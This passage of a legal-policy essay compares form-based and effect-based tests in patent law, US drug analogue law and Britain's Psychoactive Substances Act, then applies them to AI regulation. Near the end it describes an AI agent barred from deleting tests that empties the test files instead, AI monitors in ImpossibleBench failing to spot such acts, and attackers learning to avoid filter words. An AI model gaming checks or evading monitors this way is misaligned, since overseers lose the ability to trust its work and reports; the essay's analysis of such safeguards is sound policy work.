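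In *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co* (2002), the US Supreme Court settled how much an inventor gives up by narrowing a patent claim. Festo made a cylinder that uses magnets to move objects. While seeking its patents, it narrowed its claims to cylinders with two one-way sealing rings and, in one patent, a sleeve made of magnetizable material. A competitor, SMC, then sold a similar cylinder with one two-way ring and a sleeve that couldn't be magnetized.

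A lower court had ruled that an inventor who narrows an element gives up every equivalent to it. That rule would have been clear, but the justices rejected it because a narrower claim is still an imperfect description in words. Instead, they had judges presume that the inventor gave up everything between the original wording and the narrower version, unless the inventor can show that nobody could reasonably have expected the claim to cover the substitute. For example, the substitute might have been unforeseeable at the time, or might have little to do with the reason for the change. The Court sent this case back too, and thought SMC might well win.

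Together, these limits make the outcome depend on whether the inventor could have prevented the gap. An inventor who knew about an alternative and left it out has to accept the loss, while one who couldn't have foreseen it can still rely on a test of effect. Crouch's *Looking Back* (2023) reports that judges now emphasise comparing separate elements, though the 1950 analysis remains highly influential.

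### Drugs that resemble banned ones

Drug laws have a similar problem with evasion. A list of banned substances is a test of form, and a chemist can get around it by slightly changing a molecule. The new substance isn't on the list, but it may have much the same effect.

The United States responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Its definition of an analogue has three parts, which concern whether

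1. the substance's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug on the two strictest federal lists,
2. its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or
3. the seller claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

If people are meant to consume an analogue, the law treats it like a drug on the strictest list.

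The "or" leaves it unclear whether one part is enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that it had to prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended. The Supreme Court assumed this was correct without deciding it. On that reading, the Act requires both tests, so it covers a slightly altered version of a banned drug but not an unrelated molecule that has the same effect.

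Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. He had often labelled his products "not for human consumption", a phrase taken from the Act. Other labels listed controlled drugs and stated that the product contained neither these drugs nor their analogues. The labels were an attempt to evade a test of intended effect, but the attempt was obvious because McFadden had told his customer what the powders were like.

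The Supreme Court dealt mainly with what McFadden had to know to be guilty. The trial judge had told the jury to convict if McFadden knowingly sold a substance with an effect similar to that of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it. The justices held that prosecutors must also show either that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. They sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

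JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that the ruling could make convictions harder to obtain. But the ruling also gives people some protection from a law whose limits are hard to see. Chief Justice Roberts illustrated the difficulty with a quiz about dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also use recreationally. Few people could have guessed from the drugs' effects that only hydrocodone was a controlled substance.

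Patent owners don't have to prove anything similar. Warner-Jenkinson could infringe a patent it had never heard of, since the justices held that intent plays no part in the doctrine of equivalents. The difference is reasonable because McFadden faced prison, while Warner-Jenkinson faced damages and an order to stop.

### Britain's ban by effect

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It bans the supply of any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The government wanted to end a "cat and mouse" game in which makers answered each new ban with a slightly different drug.

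A definition this broad also covers coffee and beer, so Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempted drugs already banned under the Misuse of Drugs Act, because that law carries its own, often heavier penalties. A ban based on effect therefore still needed lists of named substances and products.

Proving a substance's effect also requires a proxy. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), a laboratory first matches a seized sample to a known substance, and prosecutors then rely on test-tube experiments as evidence that the substance is psychoactive. Several defendants argued that such experiments couldn't show what synthetic cannabinoids do to a person, but the judges disagreed.

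The review compared the periods before and after the Act took effect in May 2016. The table shows some of its figures for new psychoactive substances, widely known as "legal highs".

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 60 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Users who last got theirs from a shop | 25% | 15% |
| Substances identified in the UK for the first time that year | 8 | 8 |
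| Different ones found by a Welsh drug-testing project in a year | 128 | 73 |

Open sale largely stopped. Police forces counted 332 shops that no longer sold these drugs and another 31 that had closed. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and prices appear to have risen. (The figures for shops aren't strictly comparable, because the later survey also asked about nitrous oxide.)

The fall in use is probably real. It occurred among people who also took other illegal drugs, and overall drug use didn't fall, so a general decline in drug-taking probably didn't cause it. But a household survey misses most homeless people and all prisoners, and in prisons use remained widespread and sometimes increased. The review found no significant change among children under 16.

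Evidence on harm is more mixed. Enquiries to the national poisons service fell, but they had begun to fall before the Act. The drugs became more potent, as they did elsewhere. Deaths linked to them fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

The Home Office had no good baseline for any of this. Without the Act, the government would have banned some of the same drugs under the older law, and nobody knows which ones.

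The numbers of new substances are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that makers stopped altering their drugs to get around the law. The Home Office suggests that makers still had reasons to do so, since the older British law had harsher penalties and other countries had their own lists of banned drugs. If so, makers were altering their drugs to avoid those laws, not because the Act failed to cover the new molecules.

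The older list also remained in heavy use. In 2017, prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 cases under the new Act and about 42,000 under the old one. The gap exists partly because listed drugs such as cannabis are popular and the new Act mostly doesn't punish possession. Officials also kept moving substances from the new law to the old one once they had evidence of serious harm, including 29 in June 2017 alone. The ban by effect thus covered new drugs while officials decided whether to list them.

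The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform, called the same review an admission of extensive failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), citing street dealers and the continuing arrival of new drugs. Both have a case, because the Act did well against shops but badly against the drug use that worried people most. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, combined later data from several public sources and found a gap between politically expedient legislation and harm reduction in practice.

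### Using form as a first screen

These histories suggest several ways to combine the tests for AI outputs. The one that takes the least work is to use form to decide which outputs to test for their effect.

Suppose a company's model gives a million answers a day, and 100 of them would really help someone build a weapon. A word filter flags 10,000 answers, including 60 of the dangerous ones, and expert reviewers recognise all 60. The reviewers catch most of the dangerous answers while reading only 1% of the total. But the other 40 get through unread, and that number will rise once attackers learn which words to avoid.

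A screen of this kind works best on material whose writers aren't trying to get past it. O'Brien and colleagues could filter a model's training data with a list of terms because biologists writing about dangerous viruses have no reason to hide their subject, unlike someone trying to misuse a chatbot. In copyright, if a similarity screen came first, an AI romance that copies nothing would never reach the stage where someone considers lost sales.

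### Requiring both tests

A law can instead condemn an output only if it is both similar in form to the original and a substitute for it. The American analogue law works this way on the government's reading. US copyright law comes close when a fair use defence depends on the fourth factor, because the author has to show copying and the judge then considers the effect on the market.

In theory, this gives the same verdicts as a screen followed by a test of effect. But a screen can be deliberately loose, because a false alarm leads only to a second look, while a legal requirement of similarity has to be strict enough to justify a penalty.

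A combined test would find harm only when an output both copies a work's form and substitutes for the work. It would protect thumbnails, which don't replace the originals, and most rival novels and rebuilt programs, which may replace the originals but don't copy their form. It would not help an author who loses readers to AI romances, so supporters of the market dilution theory would object to it. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one considers those romances ordinary competition.

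A test of form is a bad choice for safety because it could miss an AI answer that describes an easier route to a weapon but resembles nothing in any existing manual. Nobody benefits from competition among ways to build a bomb, whereas a new product that does the same job as an old one is often welcome in a market.

### Effect as a backstop

Lawmakers can also use a written rule for the clear cases and a test of effect for whatever falls outside the rule's wording. Patent law does this through the doctrine of equivalents, and Britain does it for new psychoactive drugs.

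The design suits AI agents well. If an agent that may not delete tests empties the test files instead, this serves the same function as deletion in much the same way and with the same result, so a backstop would treat it as forbidden. The reasoning in *Festo* suggests a sensible limit on the backstop. If the programmer had first banned all changes to the tests and then narrowed the ban to deletion, the agent could fairly conclude that some editing was allowed.

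A person or an AI monitor still has to recognise the equivalent act, and the AI monitors in ImpossibleBench often failed to do so on large software projects. A backstop that relied on such monitors would miss the same cases.

In copyright, a backstop would catch the AI romance, but also competing novels by human writers. Parliament could exempt coffee and beer because the list of harmless psychoactive substances is short, but lawmakers couldn't list the books to exempt, since almost every novel competes with others. Borrowing patent law's requirement that a substitute work in the same way as the original would lead judges back to comparing expression, because a novel wins readers through its characters, scenes and prose.

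A backstop also gives people less notice, which lawmakers can soften by limiting whom they punish. One option is Black's preferred approach, in which officials rewrite the rule when they find a gap and apply the new version only from then on. This is fair to developers, but the new rule may come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Another option is to punish only those who knew what they were supplying, as in *McFadden*. But an AI company that learned from a careful uplift trial that its model was dangerous could be liable for releasing it, while a company that ran no trial could say it didn't know. Lawmakers who wanted a knowledge requirement would therefore also have to make developers test their models.
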